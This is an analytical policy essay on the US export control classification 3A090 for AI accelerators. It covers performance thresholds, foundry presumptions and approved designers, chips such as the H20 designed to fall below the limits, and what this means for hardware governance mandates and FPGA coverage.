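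License terms help a vendor's case only a little. Since 2017, Nvidia's GeForce driver license has prohibited datacenter deployment, except for blockchain processing. Nvidia adopted the clause years before 3A090 existed, so it wasn't trying to influence the classification. It presumably wanted large customers to buy its more expensive datacenter cards. The clause is decent evidence that Nvidia doesn't market GeForce cards for datacenters, but it also suggests that the cards work well enough there for Nvidia to see a need to prohibit that use.

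Actual sales matter only indirectly, because the test concerns what a vendor designs and advertises. A gaming card doesn't become a datacenter chip because a customer puts it in a server. But if the vendor's own sales team regularly offered gaming cards in bulk to cloud companies, those offers would themselves be marketing for datacenters, even if the vendor's website advertised the cards only for gaming.

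### Gaming cards in servers

Vendors control their own marketing, so critics can fairly object that the datacenter test lets companies help choose their own classification. Buyers can also ignore a chip's intended use. O'Gara and colleagues describe customers connecting gaming GPUs to train AI systems.

3A090 covers any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, however it is marketed. This limits a single uncovered chip to about 30% of an H100's TPP, but a buyer can get any number of them. Four RTX 4090Ds have more combined TPP than one H100, and a mandate based on 3A090 would not apply to a shipment of them of any size.

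The RTX 4090D has 24 gigabytes of memory, compared with 80 for the standard H100, and it lacks Nvidia's fast direct link between GPUs. As with other small chips, these limits hinder training a very large model more than running many copies of a smaller one.

BIS's November 2026 license requirement for datacenters that serve Chinese companies also applies to cards above the line. It covers every 3A090 item except high-bandwidth memory, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), so it includes gaming cards. Its threshold is 12 million TPP, or about 2,270 RTX 4090s. The requirement is in part 744 of the EAR, and under the December 2025 text of license exceptions NAC and ACA, exporters can't use them where part 744 requires a license, except in one narrow case. If BIS has kept that rule, an exporter that knows its RTX 4090s are going to such a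 datacenter can't use either license exception, however Nvidia markets the card.

The new control doesn't cover the RTX 4090D, because it applies to items that already meet 3A090 or related entries. A datacenter could install any number of these cards without making them 3A090 items.

A vendor that wants a serious datacenter business will probably have to accept the datacenter classification. Large customers typically want tested server configurations, long warranties and technical support, and it is hard to offer these without producing documents that look like datacenter marketing.

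Nvidia can sell chips with a TPP below 4,800 to gamers in large numbers and let buyers decide how to use them. A startup that makes only datacenter accelerators can't say its chips are for gaming. If its first chip has a TPP of 2,000 and a density of 6, it meets paragraph a. A mandate that borrowed the definition would then apply to the startup's chip but not to an Nvidia gaming card with more than twice the TPP.

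## Who decides which side of the line a chip falls on?

In most cases the vendor decides. BIS doesn't test chips before they go on sale, and an exporter doesn't need an official ruling before shipping one. The main exception applies to companies that manufacture or package chips for others. Since January 2025 they have had to treat an advanced chip as a 3A090.a datacenter chip unless a source that BIS trusts provides evidence that it isn't one.

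### How a vendor classifies its own chip

Suppose Tarnwick's small inference card, the Tack, has a TPP of 1,500. Tarnwick's engineers calculate that figure from the design and take the die area from the chip's layout. A compliance officer compares both figures with the thresholds. At 1,500 the card falls outside 3A090 whether or not it is a datacenter product, so the officer looks for another entry, probably 3A991, which has much lighter controls. Tarnwick then gives the ECCN to its distributors and the companies that build the card into servers, who use it in their own export filings.

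Those companies rarely repeat the calculation, so a mistake at Tarnwick spreads to everyone who ships the card. A new version of the card could also need a different ECCN. If Tarnwick raised the clock speed by 7%, for example, the TPP would be 1,605.

A vendor can ask BIS for a formal classification, which gives the ECCN of a specific product. It can also ask for an advisory opinion on how BIS interprets the rules, such as whether a workstation card counts as a datacenter product. BIS relies on the facts in the request, so a ruling based on the wrong TPP wouldn't protect the vendor much.

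The company that exports a misclassified chip is normally liable, even if it copied the ECCN from the designer in good faith. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the civil penalty can reach $300,000 per violation (adjusted for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. BIS doesn't have to prove intent. Willful violations are crimes punishable by up to 20 years in prison. The designer is liable for its own exports and possibly for other companies' exports if it caused the violation or misled BIS.

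This gives cautious companies a reason to treat borderline products as controlled. In 2023, one commenter warned the Bureau of Industry and Security that smaller firms might "over-comply" by holding back exports that the rules allow. A governance mandate with similar penalties would probably lead some vendors to build the required feature into chips the mandate doesn't cover.

### What counts as evidence

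BIS assumes that a chip's peak performance is the highest figure its manufacturer claims, so a datasheet has legal weight. A startup that advertises a TPP of 1,650 for a chip that reaches only 1,550 may have put its product into 3A090. The entry doesn't specify whether the startup could rebut the assumption with test results.

Many startups publish no datasheet and share specifications only with customers who sign a confidentiality agreement. This doesn't exempt them, because the formula uses the theoretical maximum, which the startup can calculate. A confidential datasheet probably also counts as a manufacturer's claim. But competitors, researchers and journalists can't check the startup's result, and BIS would have to ask for the documents.

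Die area is a limited problem because the vendor always knows it, and an outsider can open the package and measure the die. For a datacenter chip with one non-planar die, 3A090 coverage depends on the area only if the TPP is between 1,600 and 2,400.

Within that range, a distributor that knows only a chip's TPP may not be able to classify it, because the classification can also depend on die area. For example, a datacenter chip with a TPP of 2,000 meets paragraph a if its die is smaller than about 338 mm², meets paragraph b if the die is between that and 625 mm², and falls outside the entry if the die is larger.

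The entry also doesn't mention circuits that the vendor has disabled. If the vendor permanently disables some of a chip's cores at the factory, those cores can't add to even its theoretical peak performance, so the natural reading leaves them out of TPP. Their area still counts toward performance density. The vendor should keep evidence that a customer can't turn the cores back on.

Firmware limits are harder to defend. If the hardware could reach a TPP of 5,200 but firmware holds it to 4,600, the safer figure to use is probably 5,200, even if the vendor advertises the lower one. Such limits can also fail. In 2021 Nvidia limited the RTX 3060's speed at cryptocurrency mining, then accidentally removed the limit a few weeks later by releasing a test driver.

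Clock speed raises a similar question, because users can often increase it. An Nvidia RTX 4090D running 2% faster than advertised would be just over the threshold for gaming cards. Classification probably depends on the advertised speed, because otherwise a vendor could never be sure that its customers wouldn't change a chip's classification.

### Why BIS stopped relying on the customer's word

A foundry often knows less about a chip than its designer does. It makes dies from the customer's layout file, and another company may package them. In 2023 BIS told foundries to treat a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory as a warning sign. Otherwise, foundries relied largely on what customers told them.

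The best-known failure involved TSMC. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* reports that chips TSMC made for Sophgo, a Chinese designer, turned out to be Huawei's Ascend 910B AI accelerators. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, wrote in August 2026 that Huawei had obtained millions of dies this way.

In its January 2025 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave several reasons why foundries couldn't reliably catch such cases. Chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could also meet 3A090. Contracts could forbid a foundry to analyze the customer's design file, and even without that restriction, the foundry might struggle to work out a chip's performance from the file. A customer could also order a die that looked harmless and have a packaging company combine it with others into a controlled product. BIS therefore turned to the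 manufacturing process and the number of transistors, which manufacturers could check themselves.

### The presumption in Note 1

Note 1 to 3A090.a applies when a foundry or packaging company exports a logic chip made at 16/14 nanometers or below, or with non-planar transistors. The company must presume that the chip is a 3A090.a item designed or marketed for datacenters. The January 2025 version of the note gave it three ways to overcome the presumption:

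- An approved or authorized designer provides a datasheet or other attestation of TPP and performance density showing that 3A090.a doesn't cover the chip.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other arms-embargoed countries, and attests that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packaging company on BIS's approved list makes the same attestation about the transistor count.

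For packages without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029. The February 2025 text gives no higher limit for 2028, so read literally, the limit drops back to 30 billion that year. Another passage reverses the test by requiring foundries to presume that chips *below* the limit are covered. The rule's preamble states the test correctly, so both are probably drafting errors.

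The company can estimate the count by multiplying the die's area by the number of transistors the process can fit per square millimeter. On a process that fits 140 million, a die reaches 30 billion transistors at about 214 mm². This usually overestimates the count, because real designs don't pack transistors that tightly everywhere. In close cases, the company can use design software to estimate the count from the layout file.

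A low transistor count is weaker evidence than BIS suggests. The agency considers it "very unlikely" that a package under the 30-billion-transistor limit is an advanced AI chip. But the H100 has 80 billion transistors and a TPP of 15,832. A chip with the same ratio of TPP to transistors and just under 30 billion transistors would have a TPP of about 5,900, enough to meet a.1. The attestation would overcome the presumption that the chip is a 3A090.a item, even though it would be one.

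The rules can also misclassify a laptop processor as a datacenter AI chip. Apple's M3 Max, a laptop processor, has 92 billion transistors. Apple is an approved designer, so its own figures can be used to classify the chip. A foundry making a similar processor for an unknown company would have to presume that it was a datacenter AI chip.

### Approved and authorized designers

Approved designers are companies that US agencies have vetted and BIS has listed by name. The first list had 33, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Google's parent Alphabet and Tesla. Cerebras, a younger AI chip company, was on it, but its competitors Groq and Tenstorrent were not. The agencies considered each company's export record, its ability to prevent diversion, and whether it had a long history of buying advanced chips, which a new company can't have.

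Authorized status was meant to cover other designers temporarily. A designer qualified if it was headquartered in Taiwan or a Group A:1 or A:5 country (mostly US allies), had no disqualifying ties to China or another embargoed country, and agreed to give its foundry information for BIS. The foundry reports this information every quarter, along with a questionnaire covering, for example, whether the customer is a real business and whether anyone seems to be overpaying.

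The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) originally planned to tighten these terms after April 13, 2026. From then on, a designer would also have to apply for approved status, and its authorized status would end 180 days after it applied. Six days before the deadline, BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to December 31, 2026, to give companies more time to apply and BIS more time to process applications. BIS expected the extension to add about 20 approved designers.

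The 180 days run from the application date, which can penalize companies that applied early. A designer that applied in June 2026 and still has no decision at the end of the year would, on a literal reading, lose its authorized status immediately. One that applies on December 31 would keep it until June 29, 2027.

The November 2026 rule made the designer's location more important. According to National Law Review, the transistor count no longer helps a foundry overcome the presumption if the designer or its ultimate parent is in Country Group D:1, D:4 or D:5, or in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Instead, the designer must generally be approved or authorized. The table shows how a foundry in Taiwan that packages the chips itself there could overcome the presumption in December 2026 for two driverless-car processors, neither of which is a 3A090 item.

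| Designer | Chip with 20 billion transistors | Chip with 40 billion transistors |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla (approved) | Tesla's datasheet or the transistor count | Tesla's datasheet |
| Japanese startup (authorized) | The startup's attestation or the transistor count | The startup's attestation |
| Philippine startup (neither) | The transistor count | No way to overcome it |
| Malaysian startup (neither) | No way to overcome it | No way to overcome it |

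If the presumption stands, the foundry must follow the license requirements for 3A090.a. The November rule also requires a license when a foundry or packaging company exports a 3A090.a chip to any destination for a designer that is neither approved nor authorized. Holland & Knight points out that Israeli designers can't become authorized, so those without approved status face immediate disruption.

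The effects may already extend beyond AI chips. The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026) relays a Nikkei Asia report that TSMC paused several shipments to Chinese and non-Chinese designers while it checked their compliance. A source told Nikkei that the rule affects smartphone and autonomous-driving processors. TSMC hasn't confirmed the pause.

### Could a governance mandate use the same device?

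When vendors classify their own chips, missing information tends to help them, because BIS has to find out that a chip meets 3A090 before it can act. Note 1 reverses this for foundries and packaging companies, which must treat a chip as covered if nobody trustworthy provides the facts. The presumption doesn't bind anyone else, so the chip's designer still classifies it independently.

A mandate could use a similar presumption to reach vendors that regulators have never heard of. Even a startup that publishes no datasheet needs a foundry to make its chip. Only a few foundries can make these chips, which is why the Bureau of Industry and Security made them report on their customers.

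A wrong presumption would cause more trouble under a mandate than in export control, where it leads to a license application and a delay. If a mandate required a new circuit, the designer would need to know before production started whether the chip was covered. If audits or firmware were enough, a vendor wrongly presumed to be covered could comply at modest cost until it had sorted out the classification.

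The list of approved designers would also work poorly for a hardware mandate. BIS vetted these companies for the risk that they would misreport a chip's performance and let it reach China. Under a mandate, an established vendor would have its own reason to report a TPP just below the threshold, which is to avoid the cost of the feature. The government would be relying on reports from the vendors with the most chips in datacenters.

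A better version would probably apply the presumption to every designer and let each overcome it with the same evidence. A company could file its TPP, die area and marketing documents with BIS before production, with penalties for false statements, and BIS could test samples. Nvidia would have to file too, but a startup wouldn't need a long purchasing history to prove its chip was small.

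## How have designers built products below the thresholds?

Designers have mostly cut the quantity that the rule measured and left the rest of the chip alone. The first version of 3A090 had a threshold for the speed of links between chips, so Nvidia, Intel and the Chinese company Biren slowed the links. The October 2023 version dropped that threshold and added one for performance density, so Nvidia reduced arithmetic speed and kept a very large die with fast memory. In 2025 the US government responded with letters requiring export licenses based on memory bandwidth, which 3A090 still does not measure for processors.

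### Slower links under the 2022 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) originally applied 3A090 only to chips that had both the equivalent of a TPP of at least 4,800 and the ability to exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) with other chips. This bandwidth was the total in both directions over all connections except those to working memory.

A vendor could therefore keep a chip outside the entry by missing either condition, and slowing the links sacrificed less than slowing the arithmetic. Nvidia's A100 has twelve links of 50 GB/s each, plus a connection to the host computer that adds 64 GB/s. For the A800, its version for China, Nvidia left eight links working and did not change the arithmetic speed. It did the same with the H800, the Chinese version of the H100.

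| Chip for China | TPP | Original transfer rate (GB/s) | Reduced transfer rate (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A800 | 4,992 | 664 | 464 |
| Nvidia H800 | 15,832 | 1,028 | 528 |
| Intel Gaudi 2, China version | about 6,900 | 664 | 589 |
| Biren BR100 | about 16,400 | 640 | 576 |

These rates include the host connection. Intel removed three of the Gaudi 2's 24 network ports, leaving the most it could keep under the limit, since a 22nd port would have brought the total to 614 GB/s. Biren's new figure is consistent with removing one of the BR100's eight links. Nvidia cut more than it had to, since an A800 with ten links would still have been under the limit.

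The limit applied to chips that "have or are programmable to have" the transfer rate, so slowing a chip with a setting that a customer could reverse would not have exempted it. Nvidia said nobody could reprogram the A800 to exceed the limit. The four chips instead fell under 3A991.p, a new paragraph with anti-terrorism controls that did not require a license for most sales to China.

Biren slowed its chip to keep its manufacturer, not to sell in a foreign market as Nvidia did. Biren is based in Shanghai and depended on TSMC to make the BR100, and the 2022 rule also covered some chips that foreign factories made with US technology. In October 2023 the US government added Biren to the Entity List, which subjects companies to special license requirements. After that, a lower transfer rate could no longer help.

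Slower links mainly hurt the training of large models. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, worked around the problem by programming 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800 to manage communication between chips, according to ICLE, a law and economics research center. This left about 15% fewer units for ordinary arithmetic, but DeepSeek still trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s.

A magazine article, *Nvidia swerves Chinese sanctions*, puts the A800 and H800 at about 70% of the performance of the A100 and H100. That figure is close to the ratio of the A800's link speed to the A100's, but it is probably too low for any task that fits on one chip, because Nvidia did not change the tensor arithmetic.

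*The H20 Problem*, a paper from the Washington think tank IFP, says the H800 was on the market for nearly seven months before the government blocked its sale. The October 2023 rule blocked it by removing the transfer-rate condition. The H800 and A800 then met paragraph a on processing performance alone.

### The H20 and the 2023 thresholds

Nvidia responded with three datacenter products for China. The most powerful, the H20, uses the H100's die design with many of its processing units disabled and the rest slowed down.

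Nvidia's specifications for the H20 list 296 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second. Multiplying by 8 gives a TPP of 2,368, and dividing that by the die's 814 mm² gives a density of about 2.9. The H20 therefore falls outside 3A090, because its TPP is just under 2,400 and its density is under 3.2. The 16-bit figure, 148 trillion, gives the same TPP.

The H20's two smaller siblings each use a different part of the space that the thresholds leave open.

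| Chip | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Performance density | Closest threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | TPP of 2,400 |
| L20 | 1,912 | 609 | 3.1 | Density of 3.2 |
| L2 | 1,544 | about 295 | 5.2 | TPP of 1,600 |

The H20's disabled circuits reduced its performance but helped it stay under the density limits, because their area still counts toward density. A new die with the same TPP and no idle silicon, at the H100's density, would have measured only about 122 mm² and met the criteria in paragraph a. The H20 needed more than 740 mm² to stay outside the entry. The existing H100 die was already that large, and using it also spared Nvidia the cost of a new design.

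The H20 has about 15% of the H100's arithmetic performance, but its memory is larger (96 gigabytes against 80) and faster (4,000 GB/s against 3,350). Nvidia could also restore the full 900 GB/s link speed, because the rule no longer limited it. The H20 is poor value for training but much better for generating text, which depends heavily on memory bandwidth.

Chinese companies bought Nvidia's H20 in large numbers. TechPowerUp, a hardware news site, cites a projection of $12 billion in H20 revenue for Nvidia and a Reuters report that demand rose again in early 2025 as companies adopted DeepSeek's models. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance accounted for most of the sales.

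### AMD's and Intel's versions

AMD sold a reduced version of its MI300X accelerator in China as the MI308. It has not published a datasheet that would let outsiders easily confirm the TPP, but the MI300X's construction shows how high it could be. The MI300X has eight arithmetic dies on top of four larger base dies. All twelve have non-planar transistors, and their combined area is about 2,400 mm². If the base dies count as logic dies, which seems likely because they contain caches and communication circuits, a chip built this way could have a TPP of more than 3,800 and remain under a density of 1.6.

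A single-die design like the H20 can't exceed a total processing performance of 2,400 without being controlled. The density rule therefore favors a company whose accelerator already uses a lot of silicon, even if much of that silicon does no arithmetic. Stacking the dies doesn't reduce the benefit, because the formula adds up their areas rather than using the package's footprint.

AMD's first attempt reportedly failed. In early 2024 the Commerce Department told the company that an earlier chip for China still needed a license.

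Intel announced two Chinese versions of its Gaudi 3 accelerator in April 2024. It kept the original's 128 gigabytes of memory and 3,700 GB/s of memory bandwidth, but halved the main version's maximum power from 900 to 450 watts. Processing performance must have fallen by much more than half, since the original has a TPP of more than 25,000 and a datacenter chip can stay outside the entry only if its TPP is below 4,800. Nvidia had also cut processing performance while preserving memory with the H20.

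### License letters and memory bandwidth

BIS can require a license by writing to a particular company, without changing the control list. Nvidia said in a filing that the government told it on April 9, 2025 that it needed a license to export the H20 to China. The requirement also applied to any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The government said it was concerned that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia warned investors of up to $5.5 billion in charges, and AMD, which faced a similar requirement for the MI308, warned of up to $800 million.

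Nvidia's filing gave no numerical thresholds beyond the comparison with the H20. Intel reportedly gave its Chinese customers more exact ones. A chip would need a license if it met any of these:

- memory bandwidth of 1,400 GB/s or more
- input and output bandwidth of 1,100 GB/s or more
- a combined total of 1,700 GB/s or more

The H20 exceeds the memory figure almost three times over. The L20, at 864 GB/s, is well under it.

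Nvidia's later products suggest that it worked to the same figures. Its RTX Pro 6000D, a card for China with ordinary graphics memory, reportedly had a memory bandwidth of 1,398 GB/s. The company also replaced the RTX 5090D, a gaming card with 1,792 GB/s, with a version limited to 1,344 GB/s. Both versions of the RTX 5090D have a TPP of about 4,750, so Nvidia had fitted the newer one to both an arithmetic limit and a bandwidth limit.

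The letters required a license to export the H20 and the MI308 to China but left both chips outside 3A090. A mandate covering every exported 3A090 chip would therefore have missed them, while one covering exports that require a license would have applied, at least to sales in China.

The government later relaxed its policy. In August 2025 it agreed to license H20 and MI308 sales in exchange for 15% of the revenue, and in January 2026 BIS opened case-by-case review to much faster chips. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s.

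| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Within both January 2026 limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

The January TPP limit is less than 1% above the MI325X's TPP, so officials may have chosen it with that chip in mind. IFP explains that the H200 has the same logic die as the H100 but six stacks of newer memory, compared with the H100's five stacks of an older type. The newer memory makes the H200 better at inference without changing its TPP or performance density, so both chips have the same status under 3A090's thresholds. They also have the same status under the January limits, because both are below the memory bandwidth limit of 6,500 GB/s.

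Meeting both technical limits only gets an application considered. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing Washington's new AI accelerator export rules* lists the other conditions, including a cap on shipments tied to sales in the United States, protection of foundry capacity for American customers, and third-party testing. A small vendor with few American customers could meet the technical limits and still be able to ship very few chips to China.

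The best chip available to Chinese buyers changed greatly as a result. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that the update could shrink the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. These ratios roughly match the TPP of Nvidia's B300, around 56,000, divided by that of the H20 and the H200 respectively. They compare only arithmetic performance. The B300's memory is just twice as fast as the H20's, so the original gap for generating text was probably far smaller than 23.6 times.

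### Designing for the thresholds from the start

Nvidia adapted its chips for China from other products. In *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions*, Ning and Wentzlaff (2025) studied how well chips could perform if designers treated the rules as constraints from the start. They identified the features the rules limit (TPP, transfer rate and performance density), then searched compliant designs and compared how fast each would run a large language model.

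Running such a model has two stages. During prefill, the chip reads the whole prompt and can process many words at once, so this stage depends mainly on arithmetic. During decoding, the chip produces the answer one piece at a time and has to fetch the model's numbers from memory again for each piece, so this stage depends mainly on memory.

The best compliant designs were 4% faster at prefill and 27% faster at decoding than the study's baseline, a restricted device. This difference is expected when rules limit arithmetic, because a designer who can't add more has little left to gain in prefill but can still improve decoding with faster memory. These results come from a search over possible architectures for inference, so they show what a designer could aim for but don't establish that such a chip would be profitable or good at training.

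Ning's 2025 thesis, *Computer Architecture Under Economic Constraints*, calls current regulations counterintuitive from a chip architect's perspective. The density test is probably the clearest example. Architects normally try to get more performance from each square millimeter because silicon is expensive, but the test rewards them for lowering that figure in chips with a TPP between 1,600 and 4,800.

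Ning and Wentzlaff propose that regulators add architectural limits to the existing measures. Two chips with the same TPP score can run a model at very different speeds, so any TPP threshold covers some chips that are slow in practice and excludes some that are fast. When they combined performance measures with architectural constraints, the spread of results among similarly rated designs became up to 42.4 times narrower. That is the best case, but it suggests that even a few extra measurements could make a definition track real performance much better.

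They also argue that architectural features could replace the datacenter test. A regulator could exempt gaming chips whose architecture limits their AI performance. A vendor would then have to change a chip's hardware, not just its marketing, to change its classification, and buyers who put exempt chips in a datacenter would get less AI performance from them.

The main drawback of basing a governance mandate on internal features, such as cache sizes and the arrangement of arithmetic units, is that they are harder to verify than TPP. A rule written around today's architectures could also become outdated faster than one based on total throughput.

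### What each design changed

The table groups the choices by the quantity they alter and shows how each affects a datacenter chip under the current entry.

| Quantity | Example | What the buyer loses | Effect on 3A090 coverage today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | H20, L2 | Speed, especially in training | Can take the chip outside |
| Die area | H20, with much of its die disabled | Little directly, but the vendor pays for idle silicon | Can take the chip outside if its TPP is between 1,600 and 4,800 |
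| Memory | H20, with faster memory than the H100 | Nothing | None |
| Interconnect | A800, H800, Gaudi 2, BR100 | Speed when many chips work together | None since October 2023 |
| Number of chips | Seven H20s in place of one H100 | Power, space and communication time | None, if each chip counts separately |
| Stated market | RTX 4090D | Datacenter support and fast links | Raises the TPP limit to 4,800 |

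A vendor can now improve a chip's memory or interconnect without bringing it under 3A090, so these are the natural ways to compensate for reduced arithmetic performance. Nvidia used both in the H20, and Intel kept the Gaudi 3's fast memory. The 2025 letters ruled out these options for sales to China, but 3A090 itself still allows them.

Buyers choose how many chips they use, so a threshold for individual products can't easily control the number. Ansari points out that export controls assume someone can stop restricted buyers from combining weaker chips, but provide no way to do so. BIS's November 2026 rule on datacenters doesn't change this, because H20s would not count toward its total, however many a datacenter held.

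A mandate would have a similar weakness. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes one way to get around a system of governed chips, which is to stockpile legal chips that lack the mechanism and train prohibited models on them. Aarne and Petrie conclude that an international body would have to register or otherwise manage such stocks. A mandate that applies only at the moment of export has no comparable way to find them.

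### Did smuggling replace lawful workarounds?

Some accounts treat chips designed to fall just below the thresholds as a problem that BIS had largely solved by the end of 2023. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes the October 2023 and December 2024 changes as closing loopholes and strengthening limits on chipmaking tools, and the AI Diffusion Framework of early 2025 as a measure against smuggling. *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, likewise says that officials were by then concerned with diversion through third countries and with shell companies ordering chips from TSMC. On this view, a mandate should focus less on chips just below the thresholds and more on covered chips that are smuggled or diverted.

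The argument is strong for training chips. Before October 2023, a Chinese company could lawfully buy an H800, which matched the H100's tensor performance. Afterwards, the best Nvidia chip it could lawfully buy had 15% of that performance. A company that wanted H100s for training had to smuggle them, rent them abroad or do without. CNAS (2026), another Washington think tank, argues that a worldwide shortage of AI chips makes the smuggling problem even more urgent, and recommends location verification to keep scarce chips from reaching unauthorized users.

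The argument doesn't work for inference chips, because lawful sales continued until April 2025. At the reported H20 price of $12,000 to $15,000, the projected $12 billion would have bought 800,000 to a million chips.

CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports estimates that more than a million deliberately downgraded Nvidia chips reached China through gray markets, but IFP says American companies sold the H800 and H20 to Chinese firms freely. IFP's account is more plausible, since Nvidia downgraded the chips so it could sell them legally, and a million chips is close to what lawful H20 revenue would imply. Some downgraded chips may have gone through intermediaries, especially after each ban, but most probably didn't need to.

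Location verification can help with smuggling only if the smuggled chip has the feature. It would do nothing about a million H20s that a vendor sold openly and that the definition didn't cover.

### Would a mandate produce the same designs?

A vendor has much less to gain from avoiding a mandate than from avoiding an export ban. When the United States barred H100 sales to China, Nvidia could sell a worse chip there or nothing, so it gained from any H20 it sold at a profit. Under a mandate, Nvidia could sell its best chip as long as it included the required feature. Staying outside the definition would save only the cost of that feature.

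An H100 typically sold for $25,000 to $30,000, about twice the price of an H20. A vendor that sold H20s instead of H100s to escape a mandate would give up well over $10,000 per chip. Aarne and Petrie suggest, as an illustration, that an elaborate system with duplicated security components might raise overhead from 5% to 10% of the AI chip's cost. Even 10% of a $30,000 selling price would be $3,000, far less than the vendor would lose by switching to the H20.

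Checking a chip's location should cost far less than that. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Nvidia had built location-verification technology by December 2025. A company that has the technology has little reason to redesign its flagship product to avoid using it.

A vendor whose chip is just above the threshold might find it cheaper to slow the chip than to comply with a mandate. Suppose the required feature adds 5% to the cost of each chip and customers pay in proportion to performance. A vendor could get a chip with a TPP of 1,650 below 1,600 by slowing it by slightly more than 3%, but would have to slow a chip at 2,000 by more than 20%. On these assumptions, avoidance would be worthwhile only for chips up to about 1,680, and a mandate would produce a cluster of products just under the threshold rather than another chip like the H20.

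Development costs could widen that range for small companies. If a feature costs $5 million to design and certify, a vendor selling a million chips pays $5 per chip, while a startup selling 2,000 pays $2,500. The startup might reasonably cut performance to avoid a cost that would be negligible for Nvidia. A government could reduce this difference by providing a free reference design.

Customers may also object to the feature itself. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain alleged tracking and remote shutdown risks in the H20, after American lawmakers had proposed location tracking for exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had any such back doors. If foreign buyers will pay more for a chip without a US-mandated mechanism, or refuse to buy one that has it, the vendor loses sales in addition to paying for the engineering. For those customers a mandate could resemble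 an export ban, and the vendor would again have a reason to design an exempt product.

A mandate that used the 3A090 thresholds would also exempt chips that vendors have already designed to avoid export controls. Nvidia designed the H20 in 2023 to fall below those thresholds, so it wouldn't have to spend anything more to keep the chip outside the mandate. If more generous licensing led Chinese customers to buy H200s instead of H20s, a larger share of exported chips would carry the required feature, because the H200 meets 3A090 and the H20 doesn't.

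## Are FPGAs and other reconfigurable chips covered?

3A090 applies to reconfigurable chips on the same terms as GPUs, based on TPP, performance density and the datacenter test. TPP is difficult to determine because some of a reconfigurable chip's arithmetic units exist only after the customer has loaded a circuit into it. Several current chips have a TPP above or below 1,600 depending on whether those units count.

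### How a reconfigurable chip does arithmetic

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose circuit the customer can change after buying it. It contains many small look-up tables, which can each perform any simple logic function, and wiring that can connect them in different ways. A file called a bitstream configures both the tables and the wiring. The same tables can filter network traffic or multiply matrices, depending on the bitstream, so they have no fixed arithmetic speed.

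Multipliers made from look-up tables take up a lot of space, so manufacturers add digital signal processing (DSP) blocks, which contain multipliers built in fixed silicon. The customer chooses how to connect the DSP blocks but can't make them faster than their design allows.

Some Versal chips from AMD, which bought the FPGA maker Xilinx in 2022, also contain an array of AI engines, which are small processors with their own memory and arithmetic units (AMD, *Versal Architecture and Product Data Sheet*, 2026). Customers program these engines in C or C++ instead of designing a circuit.

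A coarse-grained reconfigurable accelerator, such as SambaNova's SN40L, is a grid of complete arithmetic units, and software changes how data flows between them. SambaNova gives the SN40L's peak as 638 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which is a TPP of about 10,200. The chip therefore meets a.1 easily, whatever program it runs.

### Why the category is included

Note 3 to 3A090 lists "field-programmable logic devices", which include FPGAs, and "adaptive processors" alongside GPUs and TPUs. AMD calls its Versal chips "adaptive SoCs" (systems on a chip), so they fit either description. Note 4 refers to chips that Note 3 excludes, but Note 3 doesn't exclude any, so this is probably a drafting error. An FPGA falls outside the entry only if its performance figures don't meet the entry's thresholds, or if its TPP is below 4,800 and it isn't a datacenter product.

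After the 2022 rule, one industry commenter objected to this treatment, telling the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that programmable chips have no inherent ability to calculate or communicate. The commenter asked for a practical manual and for measures borrowed from the older FPGA entries. BIS replied in October 2023 that the rewritten 3A090 addressed the comment. It had considered a guide with its technical advisory committee but decided to simplify the calculation instead.

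BIS's answer works for DSP blocks and AI engines, whose maximum speed is fixed, but it leaves look-up tables unresolved. The formula covers "processing units on the integrated circuit", and the look-up tables in a blank FPGA aren't processing units in any ordinary sense. But the formula also uses the theoretical maximum, which BIS assumes is the highest figure the manufacturer claims.

Xilinx's *Versal Architecture and Product Data Sheet* (2022) claimed an "aggregate" of up to 228 trillion 8-bit operations per second for its AI Core series. That equals the combined throughput of the AI engines, DSP blocks and look-up tables in the VC2802, the series' fastest chip, so Xilinx counted look-up tables as multipliers in its own marketing. The comparison table in the 2026 edition has no aggregate figure. The wording of 3A090 supports either including or excluding look-up tables, but a cautious exporter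 would still include them.

### The TPP of some current chips

The VC1902, an earlier AI Core chip, has 1,968 DSP blocks, each of which performs three 8-bit multiply-accumulate steps per clock cycle. At 1.15 gigahertz, the blocks together perform about 6.8 trillion steps per second. Doubling that and multiplying by 8 gives a TPP of about 109. AMD Xilinx's *Versal ACAP AI Core Series Product Selection Guide* (2022) lists 13.6 trillion operations per second for these blocks, which gives the same TPP. The chip's AI engines add 133 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or a TPP of 1,064. The total for fixed silicon is 1,173, well below 1,600.

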